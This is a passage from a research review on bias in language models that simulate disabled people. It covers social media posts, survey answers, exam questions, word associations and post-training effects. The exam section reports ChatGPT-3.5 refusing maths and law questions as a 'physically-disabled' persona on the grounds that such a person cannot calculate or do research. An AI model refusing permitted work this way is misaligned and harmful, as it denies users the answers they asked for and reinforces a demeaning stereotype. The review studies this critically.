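For some words, the simulated and human gaps can be compared without data from non-disabled people. Disabled personas use "accessibility" more than both the generic persona and disabled people on Reddit. If the generic persona almost never uses the word, as is probably the case, the gap between the two personas is about equal to the disabled persona's rate. The gap between disabled and non-disabled people can't be larger than disabled people's rate, because non-disabled people's rate can't be below zero. The simulated gap is therefore too large, at least when comparing introductions with forum posts.

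Researchers could fill the missing cell by comparing what r/blind users post on Reddit forums about cooking, games or money with what other users post there. Many r/blind users presumably post on such forums, and most of the other users are not disabled. *DisaBench (2026)*, a test set for disability-related harms, cites an estimate that 16% of the world's population has a significant disability. If the comparison group contained that proportion of disabled people, the measured gap would be 84% of the true one, a tolerable error. The greater difficulty is ethical, because tracing someone from a disability forum to their other posts could expose a person who expected to stay anonymous.

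### People and personas answering the same questions

Two studies avoid the mismatch between forum posts and introductions by asking people and models the same questions. For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", collecting 756 self-descriptions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions as personas with matching demographic details. The study is about race. The prompts didn't mention disability, and the paper reports no results for it.

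Its results still help with the missing cell, because they show how much more positive models are than people when neither the question nor the persona concerns disability. The models' answers had higher sentiment scores than the human ones for every racial group, including White people, so at least some of the cheerfulness in the simulated disability posts is probably not specific to disability. The difference was largest for minority groups. For Hispanic personas, one sentiment classifier gave an average of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. By analogy, models might add extra positivity for disabled personas, but the posts in the 2026 experiment do not show this relative to the generic persona.

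The subjects also differed. People of every race wrote about work, family and what they wanted or liked, while minority personas repeatedly wrote about heritage, community and, for Black personas, resilience. Minority personas did this even when the prompt included an occupation and a relationship status.

The other study, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), does include disability. Its 3,200 human participants represented 16 groups, including people with impaired vision, people with ADD or ADHD, and people without disabilities. For each group, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 other people answered as they imagined a member would. In the summer of 2023, four models also answered as members of these groups. GPT-4 was the most capable of the four.

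Wang and colleagues then tested whether each model's answers were closer to those of real members or to the outsiders' imitations. They compared four models on six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per question. When asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in America, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of the 24. On immigration and climate change together, they were closer to the outsiders in 27 of 48. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 explained that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings" that others described, though there is no obvious reason why a blind person's opinion of border policy would depend on not seeing pictures of the border.

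The study counts colour-blind people as having impaired vision, and colour blindness is far more common than blindness. If many of the participants were colour-blind, their answers would naturally differ from those of a model or an outsider imagining a blind person. The comparison would then be partly between two different conditions, though the models may still portray blind people badly.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on a rating scale. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. Flattening is a separate fault from being too positive or too negative, because a model could get the average right and still leave out everyone who differs from it. In the Reddit comparison, people's posts were split between positive and negative, which suggests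 a range of moods that the simulated posts lack.

The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to having all four groups of texts, because it collected answers from people with and without disabilities and from models posing as both. In a preliminary check, they measured how far apart the answers for different groups were and reported that the models exaggerated the differences. That finding covers race, gender and age as well as disability, and it concerns the content of the answers rather than their mood. The human answers would be ideal for a direct test, but the researchers promised participants not to release them.

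### What disabled readers object to

Even a perfect match with human texts wouldn't show how disabled people feel about the simulated ones. For *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled people, including 20 who were blind and 19 who had difficulty with mobility. The groups asked a dialogue model for stories about a person with disabilities, such as one doing a job or going on an adventure, and discussed the results. The model therefore wrote about disabled people rather than as a disabled person.

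Participants objected that the stories were familiar, but rarely called them offensive. In one, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him. In another, a man with no legs becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. Other characters were the best at their jobs for no stated reason. The stories mixed pity with inspiration, and one participant concluded that "the bot has a non-disabled mind".

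Many of these readers preferred positive stories, but they accepted negative ones if the events were realistic and disability itself wasn't the cause of the tragedy. They also wanted informed details, such as a "white cane" instead of the model's "stick". When a character in a wheelchair could only cheer while his friends played basketball, participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball exists. A model could therefore match the Reddit posts' share of negative sentiment and still produce the kinds of stories these readers disliked.

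The study has no stories about non-disabled people for comparison, and its model is older than the ones Bombieri and colleagues tested. The model's writing also seems to have been much gloomier, with characters the researchers describe as often sad and lonely. Complaints about tone may go out of date faster than complaints about ignorance and missing detail.

More recent work with disabled participants has mostly examined other tasks. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compares how models and disabled people identify and explain ableism (prejudice against disabled people). The models recognised some of it, but their explanations lacked nuance and came across as judgemental. *DisaBench* is a collection of 175 prompts and 525 answers from three models. Disability specialists helped define the harms, and its design calls for people with relevant experience to label the answers, because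 they may disagree about what counts as harmful.

Some disabled people praise chatbots. *When Disability Disclosure Travels (2026)* reviews interviews in which blind users call ChatGPT "the king of knowledge" and autistic workers describe a chatbot as the only thing they can trust for help with communication. They are praising it as an assistant, though, and someone may like its help with an email without wanting it to speak for them. None of these studies showed disabled readers a mix of real and simulated first-person posts and asked which ones sounded like someone they might know.

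## When a difference in wording counts as a stereotype

One objection to calling the simulated posts stereotyped is that the prompt described the person as blind but gave no name, job or home town. Blindness was nearly all the model had to write about, and a human writer with the same instructions would have mentioned it too. On this view, a blind persona who writes about accessibility shows only that the model followed the prompt.

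The reply is a good explanation of why the disabled personas bring up disability at all, and perhaps of some of what they leave out. But naming a trait isn't always a request to write about it. A company that wants a simulated blind customer's opinion of a kettle has to mention blindness to specify the customer, and it learns little about the kettle if the answer is mostly about inclusion.

A text can also be inaccurate even if a person might have written it, so human writers are a fair benchmark only if they know the life they are describing. In the *CoMPosT* paper, Cheng and colleagues point out that people, like models, tend to produce stereotypes when they write as a member of some group without a topic. Wang and colleagues found that models' answers about living with impaired vision often resembled those of outsiders imagining such a life.

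A generalisation can be true on average and still be a stereotype when it is applied to everyone in a group. Disabled people tend to have lower incomes than others, but a model that makes every disabled persona poor treats that tendency as a rule. Cheng and colleagues add that the value of a stereotype depends on context, since it can make a character feel authentic.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a relevant detail from a stereotype:

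- Does the difference persist in tasks on which disability has no bearing?
- Is it larger than the difference between disabled and non-disabled people?
- Are the simulated people more alike than real ones?
- Does disability crowd out other parts of life?

Tasks on which disability has no bearing are hard to find. A blind customer reviewing a kettle, for example, may well care whether it clicks when it boils. But the correct answer to an exam question, such as the date of a battle, is the same for everyone. Exam questions are therefore a cleaner test than product reviews, though they don't measure tone.

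The 2026 experiment has no texts by non-disabled people, so its simulated differences cannot be compared with real ones. Without that comparison, we cannot assume that the models exaggerate, because models make some differences too small. In *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), 48 Chinese students and 12 models rated everyday episodes of help from either the helper's or the recipient's side. The students rated gratitude 0.756 points higher from the recipient's side. The gap was credibly smaller in 11 of the 12 models, and adding an identity to the prompt widened the gap by only 0.10 points on average.

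Flattening, in which simulated people are too alike, also affects answers about well-being. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that simulated answers differ too little from one another but largely preserve how well-being varies with social and economic position.

The length of the posts weakens the argument that disability crowded out other topics. Posts by disabled personas were 57 tokens longer on average, so they could devote about a quarter of their length to disability and still have as much room for topics such as hiking and coffee as the generic persona's posts.

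### Measuring caricature

Cheng and colleagues developed a way to measure part of this problem. They start from a 1975 definition of caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". For example, a cartoonist enlarges the nose that already sets a politician apart, but the drawing must still be recognizable as that politician. To count as a caricature, a simulated text must be distinguishable from what the model writes as "a person" (individuation) and must overemphasize the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic (exaggeration).

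For a blind persona complaining about a late parcel, the procedure would work like this:

1. Generate 100 complaints as the blind persona, 100 complaints as "a person", and 100 texts as the blind persona with no topic.
2. Train a classifier on 80% of the complaints and see whether it can tell the two personas apart in the rest. It works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If it does no better than chance, there is no caricature and the test stops.
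3. Use the log-odds method to find the words that separate the blind persona's texts without a topic from the ordinary complaints. Average the embeddings of the words on each side and subtract one average from the other. The result is an axis that runs from the topic to the persona.
4. Calculate how closely each set of texts points along that axis, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

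The final score rescales the result:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{persona, topic}} - c_{\text{person, topic}}}{c_{\text{persona, no topic}} - c_{\text{person, topic}}}$$

Suppose the average similarity is −0.2 for the ordinary complaints, 0.3 for the blind persona without a topic and −0.1 for the blind persona's complaints. The score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which means the blind persona's complaints are a fifth of the way from an ordinary complaint to a text about being blind.

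In the original experiments, the classifier could distinguish every persona from "a person" more often than chance. In the simulated interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for each persona, so individuation alone was little help in identifying caricatures. Exaggeration varied more, and in the online forum it was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The study had no disabled persona, but the 80-year-old persona was among the five most exaggerated in the interviews.

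A text with a low exaggeration score can still contain stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman without an assigned topic, it produced a delighted review of a vacuum cleaner, yet the woman persona had one of the lower scores. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects one kind of failure and can miss stereotypes.

The measure also compares the model only with itself, so it can show that the blind persona writes about blindness instead of the parcel, but not whether what it writes about blindness is accurate. "Blind" would almost certainly be among the words that define the persona's end of the axis, so a passing mention could raise the score. Researchers should calculate the score with and without label words. They would also need new texts, because every post in the 2026 experiment is an introduction and few of the prompts set a narrow topic.

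### Warm but not competent

A caricature score shows that a persona is exaggerated, but not what is exaggerated about it. The stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, is one way to describe that content. It holds that people judge a group by whether its members mean well (warmth) and whether they are capable (competence). According to the model, people see groups that seem to compete with their own as cold, and high-status groups as competent.

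Stereotypes of many groups mix positive and negative judgments. People often rate disabled people as warm but not competent, a combination associated with pity. They tend to rate the rich as competent but cold.

Sentiment scores can't detect this pattern, because "kind" and "brilliant" are both positive words. A persona could sound positive throughout and never appear capable. The simulated posts partly fit the pattern. "Support and Advocacy" is a theme of the disabled personas, while "project", "engineer" and "deadlines" are more typical of the generic one. But the disabled personas also use "advocating" and "victory", which hardly suggest helplessness.

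Other texts fit the stereotype to varying degrees. The stories in which characters with an intellectual disability need supervision match it closely. The biographies seem to contradict it because they stress competence, but the word "despite" implies that this competence is surprising. The hiring managers who expected bug-free code from an autistic developer, if anything, credited the candidate with too much skill. A proper test would have people rate each post separately for warmth and competence, one condition at a time.

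### Sitting exams as a disabled person

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the problem of tone by using questions with right answers. Their best-known result concerns the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. The model answered 24 sets of questions, on subjects from college mathematics and programming to law, medicine and world history, while posing as 19 personas, including "a physically-disabled person" and "an able-bodied person". The researchers used three wordings of the persona instruction and ran each three times, so every score is an average of nine runs.

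When asked directly who was better at maths, the model replied that disability had nothing to do with it. Yet when asked to answer as a physically disabled person, it scored on average 33% lower than when answering as an able-bodied one, a relative drop equivalent to going from 60% correct to 40%. The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 sets and reached 48% in the mathematical subjects.

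Refusals accounted for 58% of the disabled persona's errors. In one, the model wrote that "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". In another, it declined a law question, saying that a disabled person could not physically carry out legal research. The gap between the two personas shrank when the researchers compared only questions that both had attempted.

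The relevance objection has some force even here. One version of the instruction told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and another demanded strict accordance with the persona's identity. One of the three instructions raised the disabled persona's average drop, measured against a persona described only as "a human", from 40% to 53%. Such instructions may explain why the model looked for a limitation, but the able-bodied persona had the same instructions, and the idea that using a wheelchair prevents someone from doing algebra came from the model. Describing the persona as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions reduced the gap considerably, which suggests that the model had treated "disabled" as a statement about competence.

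The score for "a religious person" fell relative to the human persona by an amount similar to the drop for the disabled persona, while the scores for "a man" and "a woman" did not fall significantly. Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the original training text, from post-training or from rules that the developer added afterwards.

The result is now history, and even in 2023 it varied a great deal between models. The researchers tested three more with a single instruction and one run each:

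- The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 was worse than the June version. It again showed a significant gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas in 23 of the 24 sets.
- Llama-2-70b-chat had a much smaller gap between those two personas, though the disabled persona still scored below the human one.
- GPT-4-Turbo showed the least persona bias overall. Five of its 12 personas differed significantly from the human one, and the physically disabled persona was among the five, but the differences were small.

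Later work has more often tested the general idea than repeated the exact comparison. The personas that Luz de Araujo and Roth tested included 14 with health conditions, such as "person with neurological disorders". Although the instruction said only "You are a" followed by the persona, with no mention of abilities, the best and worst personas differed by as much as 38.56 percentage points in accuracy. Some of that gap may come from models following the prompt, because the personas included "uneducated person". Refusal rates also differed between social groups, and the models consistently disadvantaged certain personas. However, in some tests on MMLU, the large exam collection that supplied most of Gupta and colleagues' questions, the differences between personas are negligible and mostly random.

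*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) combines two measures for tasks without right answers. Tan and Lee tested five models on 100 social situations in which one person has more power than another, changing the demographic details in the prompts. They measured how much the meaning of the responses shifted and had an LLM judge pick the better response. Using both measures is useful for disability because a change in meaning may just be relevant, while a loss of quality is harder to excuse.

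### Filling in a survey as a disabled person

Disability is related to income and employment, so the results of Bombieri and Rospocher's survey experiment need to be compared with real statistics. The simulated disabled Americans had lower incomes and life satisfaction, usually had some college education or an associate degree instead of a bachelor's degree, and often worked fewer hours or not at all. Divorce appeared only among them.

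Several of these changes are in a realistic direction. Employment in the United States is much lower among disabled people, partly because they are older on average, and Britain's official survey found lower life satisfaction among them. But at least one change seems too large. In Gemma 3's answers, average life satisfaction fell by 3.1 points, from 7.4 to 4.3 out of 10, although the prompt didn't specify how severe the disability was. The largest fall that Lucas found among people who became disabled was 1.27 standard deviations, which is about 2.5 points if a standard deviation is about 2 points, as is typical of such scales.

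*Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* compares the simulated disabled residents with the US Census on age, sex and ethnicity. The models nearly always made these residents women, although the Census counts roughly equal numbers of disabled men and women. Disability may have little to do with this in Gemini and Gemma, which usually made the generic resident a woman too. OLMo 2 shows the effect of disability most clearly, because its residents were mostly men unless the prompt mentioned a disability.

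For most of these questions, the models nearly always gave the answer that is most common among real disabled people. Each answer is a reasonable guess on its own, but together they form a stereotype, because they can greatly exaggerate a small real difference. Suppose 55% of disabled people and 45% of other people have a certain trait. A model that always gives the likelier answer will assign the trait to every disabled person and to nobody else, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

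However, the disabled residents weren't more uniform than the generic ones. In three of the four models, their employment was more varied, with some working for charities or for themselves. In this experiment, the models made residents too similar in general, not just the disabled ones.

*Who's Asking?* comes closer to a case where disability gives the model no useful information, because the models guessed users' characteristics from questions about subjects such as finance or hospitality. When the questions did not mention disability, Llama 3.1 8B guessed that the user was male 83.1% of the time. When they mentioned sensory and cognitive disorders, one small Llama model guessed male 6.4% of the time and a large one 15.3%. For learning disorders, Llama 3.1 8B still guessed male 63.7% of the time. The prompt offered only two options per characteristic, which encourages guessing, but models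 could decline to answer, and Phi 4, the most cautious, usually did.

### Word associations and decisions

Psychologists distinguish the opinions people state from associations that show up only indirectly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted this distinction to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, which they tested in early 2024.

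They first checked GPT-4's stated position with a standard test, in which the model reads about two people and has to say, for instance, which of them is at fault, without enough information to tell. On the questions about disability, GPT-4 correctly chose "can't answer" 98.6% of the time.

The word association test is less direct. The model gets two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words, and writes one of the labels after each word. Half the words fit the stereotype of one group (*a*) and half that of the other (*b*). The bias score is:

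$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

Here *N*(*a*, *X*ₐ) is the number of words stereotypical of group *a* that the model paired with group *a*'s label, and the other terms are defined the same way. Suppose there are seven wedding words and seven office words. If the model pairs Julia with five wedding words and two office words, and Ben with the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The score is 1 if the model pairs every word with the stereotypical group's label, and 0 if it splits both sets of words evenly.

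In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people from different groups and then assigns each a task. In one version, one preschooler has to draw "painful" and the other "joyful". The score is the share of decisions that go against the marginalised group, so 0.5 means no bias.

The supplement that Bai and colleagues published with the paper gives these results for disability:

| Model | Word association | Decisions | Decisions, reworded |
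|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.997 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.997 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | – | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| All models | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The average association score for disability was the third highest of the 21 stereotypes tested, behind skin tone and the test that pairs the words "black" and "white" with good and bad words. The average seems to count the model with no result as zero, and would be about 0.72 without that model. Three other versions of the test gave averages from 0.56 to 0.68, so the association doesn't depend on one wording.

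The decisions are much less stable. The average of 0.65 is clearly above chance, but it fell to 0.53 in the first rewording, which is not significant, and to 0.61 in another. The contrast is most striking in GPT-4, whose associations were almost perfectly stereotyped while its decisions about disabled people were close to chance. Across all the stereotypes, GPT-4's association scores helped predict its decisions, and a one-point higher score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, but the link looks weak for disability.

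A score near 1 also means only that a model chooses consistently. Because the format permits only two labels, a model with a very slight preference could make the same choice every time. Bai and colleagues found less bias in GPT-4's decisions when they asked about one person at a time instead of two. A simulated social media post is more like the one-person question than the forced choice, because the model has nobody to compare the persona with.

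### Whether a model can have an implicit bias

The case for the term "implicit bias" is that a model rejects a generalisation when asked about it but acts on it in another task, much as people with egalitarian opinions may treat job applicants unequally. Bai and colleagues use the term for something measured indirectly and make no claim about conscious or unconscious states. The term is also a useful warning, because a developer who checks only a model's answers to questions about disability could conclude that there is nothing left to fix.

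Critics of the term can point out that the human test times people's reactions to catch responses they can't easily control, whereas the model writes down its choices. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the two kinds of score directly. The word "implicit" also suggests a real attitude hidden behind a polite one, but researchers have observed only different outputs to different prompts. Psychologists disagree about how well implicit bias predicts behaviour even in people.

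"Implicit stereotype" is a safer term if it means a generalisation that appears in what a model writes or does even though the model rejects it when asked. Applying the term requires observing both the rejection and the contrary behaviour, but it doesn't require a theory of the model's mind. ChatGPT-3.5's exam results qualify, as do GPT-4's word associations. The social media posts don't yet qualify, because Bombieri and colleagues compared what the models wrote but did not ask them whether, for instance, disabled people have fewer hobbies. Adding that question to the experiment would take very little work.

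### How the wording studies fare

The studies of wording have mostly tried only one or two of the four tests:

| Texts | Persists where disability is irrelevant | Larger than the human difference | Too alike | Crowds out other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | not tested | yes for "accessibility", unknown for mood | not tested | likely for leisure, unclear for work |
| Biographies with a disability added | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
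| Hiring dialogues | partly | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Answers to survey questions (Wang and colleagues) | yes, in at least one answer | yes, in a preliminary check of all groups together | yes | not tested |

The hiring dialogues only partly pass, because their prompt drew attention to the disability. The biographies are the hardest to judge, because their prompt required the model to mention it.

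Wang and colleagues' study is the best test of stereotyping because it used questions on subjects such as immigration and had human answers for comparison. GPT-4's remark that a blind person's views on immigration come from sounds and words is a better example of a stereotype than anything in the social media posts, although it contains no praise, pity or mention of a struggle.

Whether the posts show a stereotype also depends on the word. "Blindness" is relevant because the prompt supplied it. The case for calling "accessibility" a stereotype is stronger, because the simulated gap is larger than the human one, at least when introductions are compared with forum posts. The case for "resilience" is weak on this evidence, despite the word's reputation, because it barely distinguished the disabled personas from the generic one.

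## What causes the difference and what reduces it

Bombieri and colleagues think the cheerfulness of the simulated posts comes from post-training, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If raters and safety rules penalise negative text, a model may learn to "err on the side of positivity". The researchers suggest that the extra sadness of the disabled personas comes from the web, where writers often connect disability with negative emotions.

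The researchers could not test either explanation, because all three models had already been through post-training. Besides training, they mention safeguards, which can include separate programs that screen a chatbot's answers. But they ran Mixtral on their own hardware, presumably without such a program, and its posts were still nearly all positive. This weakens the case that screening programs explain the result.

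The paper also describes "overcompensation", in which efforts to remove insults lead a model to exaggerate its praise of a marginalised group. Overcompensation would raise the tone only for groups like disabled people, not for everyone as general cheerfulness would. The generic persona was as cheerful as the disabled ones, so the posts give little support to overcompensation.

### What models learn about disability from text

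Models from before about 2020 had no post-training of this kind, so any association they make between disability and misery must come from their training text. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "A deaf person is ___" and took its ten most likely words. They put each word into "A person is ___" and scored the sentiment of that sentence, so the mention of disability could not affect the score directly. Most of the disability phrases produced a larger share of negative-scoring words than phrases about people without disabilities did.

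Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a possible source of such associations in a public collection of online comments. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection. They used the log-odds method to find words typical of these comments, which included "homeless" (12.2), scoring higher than "treatment" (9.6), as well as "guns" (8.4) and "drugs" (6.2).

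This analysis is suggestive, but it does not show where BERT's associations came from, because BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, not from these comments. The researchers also repeated the 1,030 toxic comments until they equaled the 3,859 non-toxic ones in number, which inflates the scores and gives toxic comments far more weight than they have in real discussions. The collection had fewer than 100 comments for each of the other types of disability, so the analysis does not cover blindness or deafness.

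*A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2022) tested 13 models. Eleven were word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that researchers can add and subtract. In one of them, "good" plus "disabled" minus "non-disabled" gave "bad", while the reverse calculation gave "great". The other two, BERT and GPT-2, completed 7,500 sentences each. BERT completed "A man has ___" with "changed" and "A deafblind man has ___" with "died".

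Venkit and colleagues used VADER to score the sentiment of the completed sentences after removing the disability terms. In the embeddings, disability terms lowered the score by 0.09 on average, but terms such as "neurotypical" also lowered it by 0.07. The researchers explain that people mostly use such words when discussing disability. The contrast was clearer in BERT and GPT-2, where disability terms lowered the score by 0.06 and non-disability terms raised it by 0.01.

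Penn State's press release *AI language models show bias against people with disabilities, study finds* reports that disability terms turned a positive score negative 86% of the time in a model trained on Twitter. In the paper, that model's average change was only −0.01, which was not significant, so many of the flips must have been tiny or have gone from negative to positive.

The evidence from older models supports a modest negative association with disability. This may not reflect prejudice, because the web also contains disabled people's own writing, and about half of the Reddit posts in the 2026 experiment were negative. A model trained only on those posts would also associate disability with sadness.

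The association seems to persist in newer, post-trained models. *AccessEval* (2025) found that answers became more negative in tone when a question included disability-related terms. For all three models, the texts that Li and colleagues collected had lower sentiment scores when the prompt named only a disability than when it named only a gender or a social class. The way VADER scores disability terms may explain part of that gap, though the models were instructed not to state the identity outright.

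### What post-training does to tone

Bombieri and colleagues support the post-training explanation with a comparison from Li and colleagues. Across 2,518 texts per model, most of them about disabled people, average sentiment was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had improved its methods for reducing bias. But GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in size and training text, and both models had been through post-training. Llama 3 scored lower than both, at 0.64, although it came out later.

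A better test is to train one model further and compare it with the version from before that training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to give answers that users were likely to mark with a "Love" reaction. Its tone became more positive and it used more exclamation marks, while the length of its answers changed by no more than 2%. This shows that rewarding what users like can make a model more cheerful in general, without reference to any social group.

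Post-training does not always have this effect. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) compared three base models, which have had no post-training, with their post-trained versions. They gave each model the opening of an answer and measured how much frustration its continuation expressed. The base models expressed broadly similar levels. When given neutral openings of answers to number puzzles, the post-trained Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

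Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma further on just 280 pairs of answers, each with one calm and one frustrated answer, so that it would prefer the calm one. High-frustration answers fell from 35% to 0.3%. These models were not playing a persona, but the results show that a chatbot's emotional tone depends heavily on which answers its developer rewards.

Simulated people show the same positivity when disability isn't the subject. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared answers from real people and matching personas. The personas used words like "harmony" and "support" more often and words like "violence" and "corruption" less often, which the paper calls a "Pollyanna Principle" bias. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research, reports that model-written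 stories are also more uniformly positive than human ones.

Several studies suggest that post-training raises scores overall but largely preserves the differences between groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally raised the models' expertise scores but did not change the order of the demographic groups much. *Aligning to What?* (2025), which examined bias against African American English, found that biases from the original training mostly persisted after training on people's preferences.

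That combination would fit the social media posts well, since all the personas are cheerful and the disabled ones slightly less so. But neither paper measured the tone of disabled personas, and some evidence points the other way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), six models made decisions about candidates. All 22 gender biases the researchers detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured the minority group. The paper lists overcorrection in post-training as a possible cause but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence for this.

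### An experiment to separate the causes

The simplest experiment would have a base model and its post-trained version write as a disabled persona and as a generic one. OLMo is a good candidate because its developers publish its training data and methods.

A base model continues a text instead of following instructions, so the prompt "Imagine you are a person with blindness" may not work. The model should instead be given the opening lines of a post to continue, in two versions that differ only in whether the writer mentions being blind. Both prompts should also include a few ordinary posts as examples. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) found that base models given only a biography wrote far too much, and that even unrelated examples helped them keep to the right format.

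Let the gap be the disabled persona's average score minus the generic persona's. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Gap in the base model | Gap after post-training | Generic persona after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text creates the gap and post-training cheers everyone up | negative | about the same | more positive |
| Post-training overcompensates for disability | negative or zero | smaller, or positive | no particular change |
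| Post-training creates the gap | zero | negative | no particular change |

VADER's sentiment score would be a poor measure because it saturates. Suppose the base model's posts have net word scores of 2 for the disabled persona and 5 for the generic one, and post-training adds 15 to both. The difference is still 3, but the gap in sentiment scores shrinks from 0.33 to less than 0.01. A general increase in cheerfulness would then look like overcompensation. Net word scores per hundred words, with the label words masked, would avoid this.

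A second experiment could use cross-tuning to show whether any gap comes from the base model or the post-training data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) devised this method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and repeated the training with three random seeds because chance can slightly change a model's behaviour. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did.

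The cross-tuning result concerns errors of judgement, and tone may behave differently, as it does in Gemma. To apply cross-tuning to disability, researchers would need two open models whose disabled personas clearly differ. If the personas' sad tone stays with the base model when researchers swap the instruction data, the pretraining text is a more likely cause than the instruction data.

The most direct method is to change the original training text. Itzhak and colleagues rule this out as too costly, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did it with writing about AI. It trained models on different mixtures of that writing, then gave them identical post-training, and the effects of the original text persisted. A study of disability could give one model more writing by disabled people and another more news and charity appeals. No published study appears to have run any of these experiments on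 simulated disabled people.

### What better prompts change

Attempts to reduce the difference are also evidence of its causes. If a model writes a more believable post when given a better prompt, it must already have learned how to do so, and the stereotyped version is only its default.

Telling a model not to stereotype seems to achieve little. Such instructions did not help much in Gupta and colleagues' exam experiments, and *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports only minor shifts when researchers changed the instructions but kept the description of the person. Instructions can affect tone more strongly. Reassuring messages cut the average frustration expressed in Gemma's answers from 4.3 to 2 on a ten-point scale, though 10.5% of the answers still expressed strong frustration.

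Asking a model to review its own answer has worked better, at least on multiple-choice questions. Iyer, Jha and Pradhan (2025), in *Examining and Mitigating Ability-bias in LLMs via Self-Reflection*, gave GPT-3.5 short scenarios involving a disabled and a non-disabled person. They then asked it to explain its answer, identify any stereotypes and rewrite it. In 140 scenarios with too little information to choose between the two people, the rewriting had these effects:

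| Answers to the 140 unclear scenarios | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contained a stereotype | 63 | 1 |
| Gave the expected answer, "cannot be determined" | 89 | 128 |

The gain of 39 expected answers is large, but 11 rewritten answers were worse than the originals, and the model sometimes added information that was not in the scenario. The instruction to look for stereotypes also hints at the expected answer, and the experiment seems to have had no control in which the model rewrote its answer without that instruction. The model mentioned fairness 41 times when explaining its rewritten answers, up from 16, so some of the change may be in how it justified them.

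*Debias It Yourself* (2026) turned techniques that psychologists use to reduce human prejudice into instructions for language models, and guided self-revision gave the most consistent improvement. Nobody seems to have tested self-review on simulated posts, where the model can't answer "cannot be determined". A model asked to remove stereotypes from a blind persona's post might change only the vocabulary, deleting "inspiring" but keeping the story of a journey towards acceptance.

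Adding personal detail to the profile is more effective, because it gives the model something to write about besides the disability. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, more detailed and realistic profiles brought the spread of simulated personalities closer to that of real people. The paper attributes many of the commonly reported problems with simulated personalities, including bias, mainly to a lack of detail.

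But the source of the detail matters. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas became more positive as models invented more of their details. Common words in these profiles included "proud" and "community", which simulated disabled people also use more than real ones do. Asking a model to add detail to a blind persona could therefore make it even more cheerful. Detail from real people is safer, and *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* recommends using a person's own past posts over a written description of them.

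### Fine-tuning on real posts

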